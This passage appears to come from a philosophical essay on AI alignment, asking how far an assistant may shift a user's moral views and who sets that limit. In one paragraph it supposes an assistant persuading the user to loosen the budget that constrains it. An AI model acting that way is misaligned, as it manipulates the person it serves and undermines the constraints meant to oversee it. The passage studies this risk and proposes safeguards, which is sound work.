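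But preferring judgment doesn't settle whether an assistant should follow Ana's view from June or from September. A document that handled her case well could still make a society more uniform. When Tomašev and colleagues added developer-defined values to their model, those values steadily drew everyone towards the same point, even without strong social influence. The researchers suggest principles that vary with the context.

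### Who decides how much influence is too much?

A defender of the fixed-rule view can point out that each of these designs needs someone to supply a standard. Constructive alignment needs a baseline and a budget, the simulation needs a direction in which values ought to move, the moral graph needs a meaning for "wiser", and even Learning Normativity needs starting assumptions. The defender will say, as with the test of legitimacy, that such a standard is what Ana really values.

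But a limit on the assistant needn't describe Ana. "Don't move her view by more than 0.2" leaves open what she will conclude about fish, and people can enforce it without working out her eventual view. Under the fixed-rule view, by contrast, a rule is supposed to yield her judgments, so an assistant that knew that rule well enough could act on a conclusion she hadn't reached.

The standard can also be provisional. Ana might start with a strict budget, find that it stops the assistant from telling her useful things, and loosen it. But an assistant that would gain from a looser budget has a reason to persuade her to loosen it, which is riggable learning applied to the standard itself. The designer could require a waiting period, or have someone other than the assistant explain the options to her. Those safeguards would have to stay in place at least while she was deciding whether to change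 them.

Someone who gives this reply accepts that something must stay fixed for a time, but not that it must be a complete rule for forming moral judgments or that it must be permanent. A designer who agrees can start with narrow limits on what the assistant does and let Ana revise them slowly. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes leave her with a view she would have given up if it had pushed a little harder.
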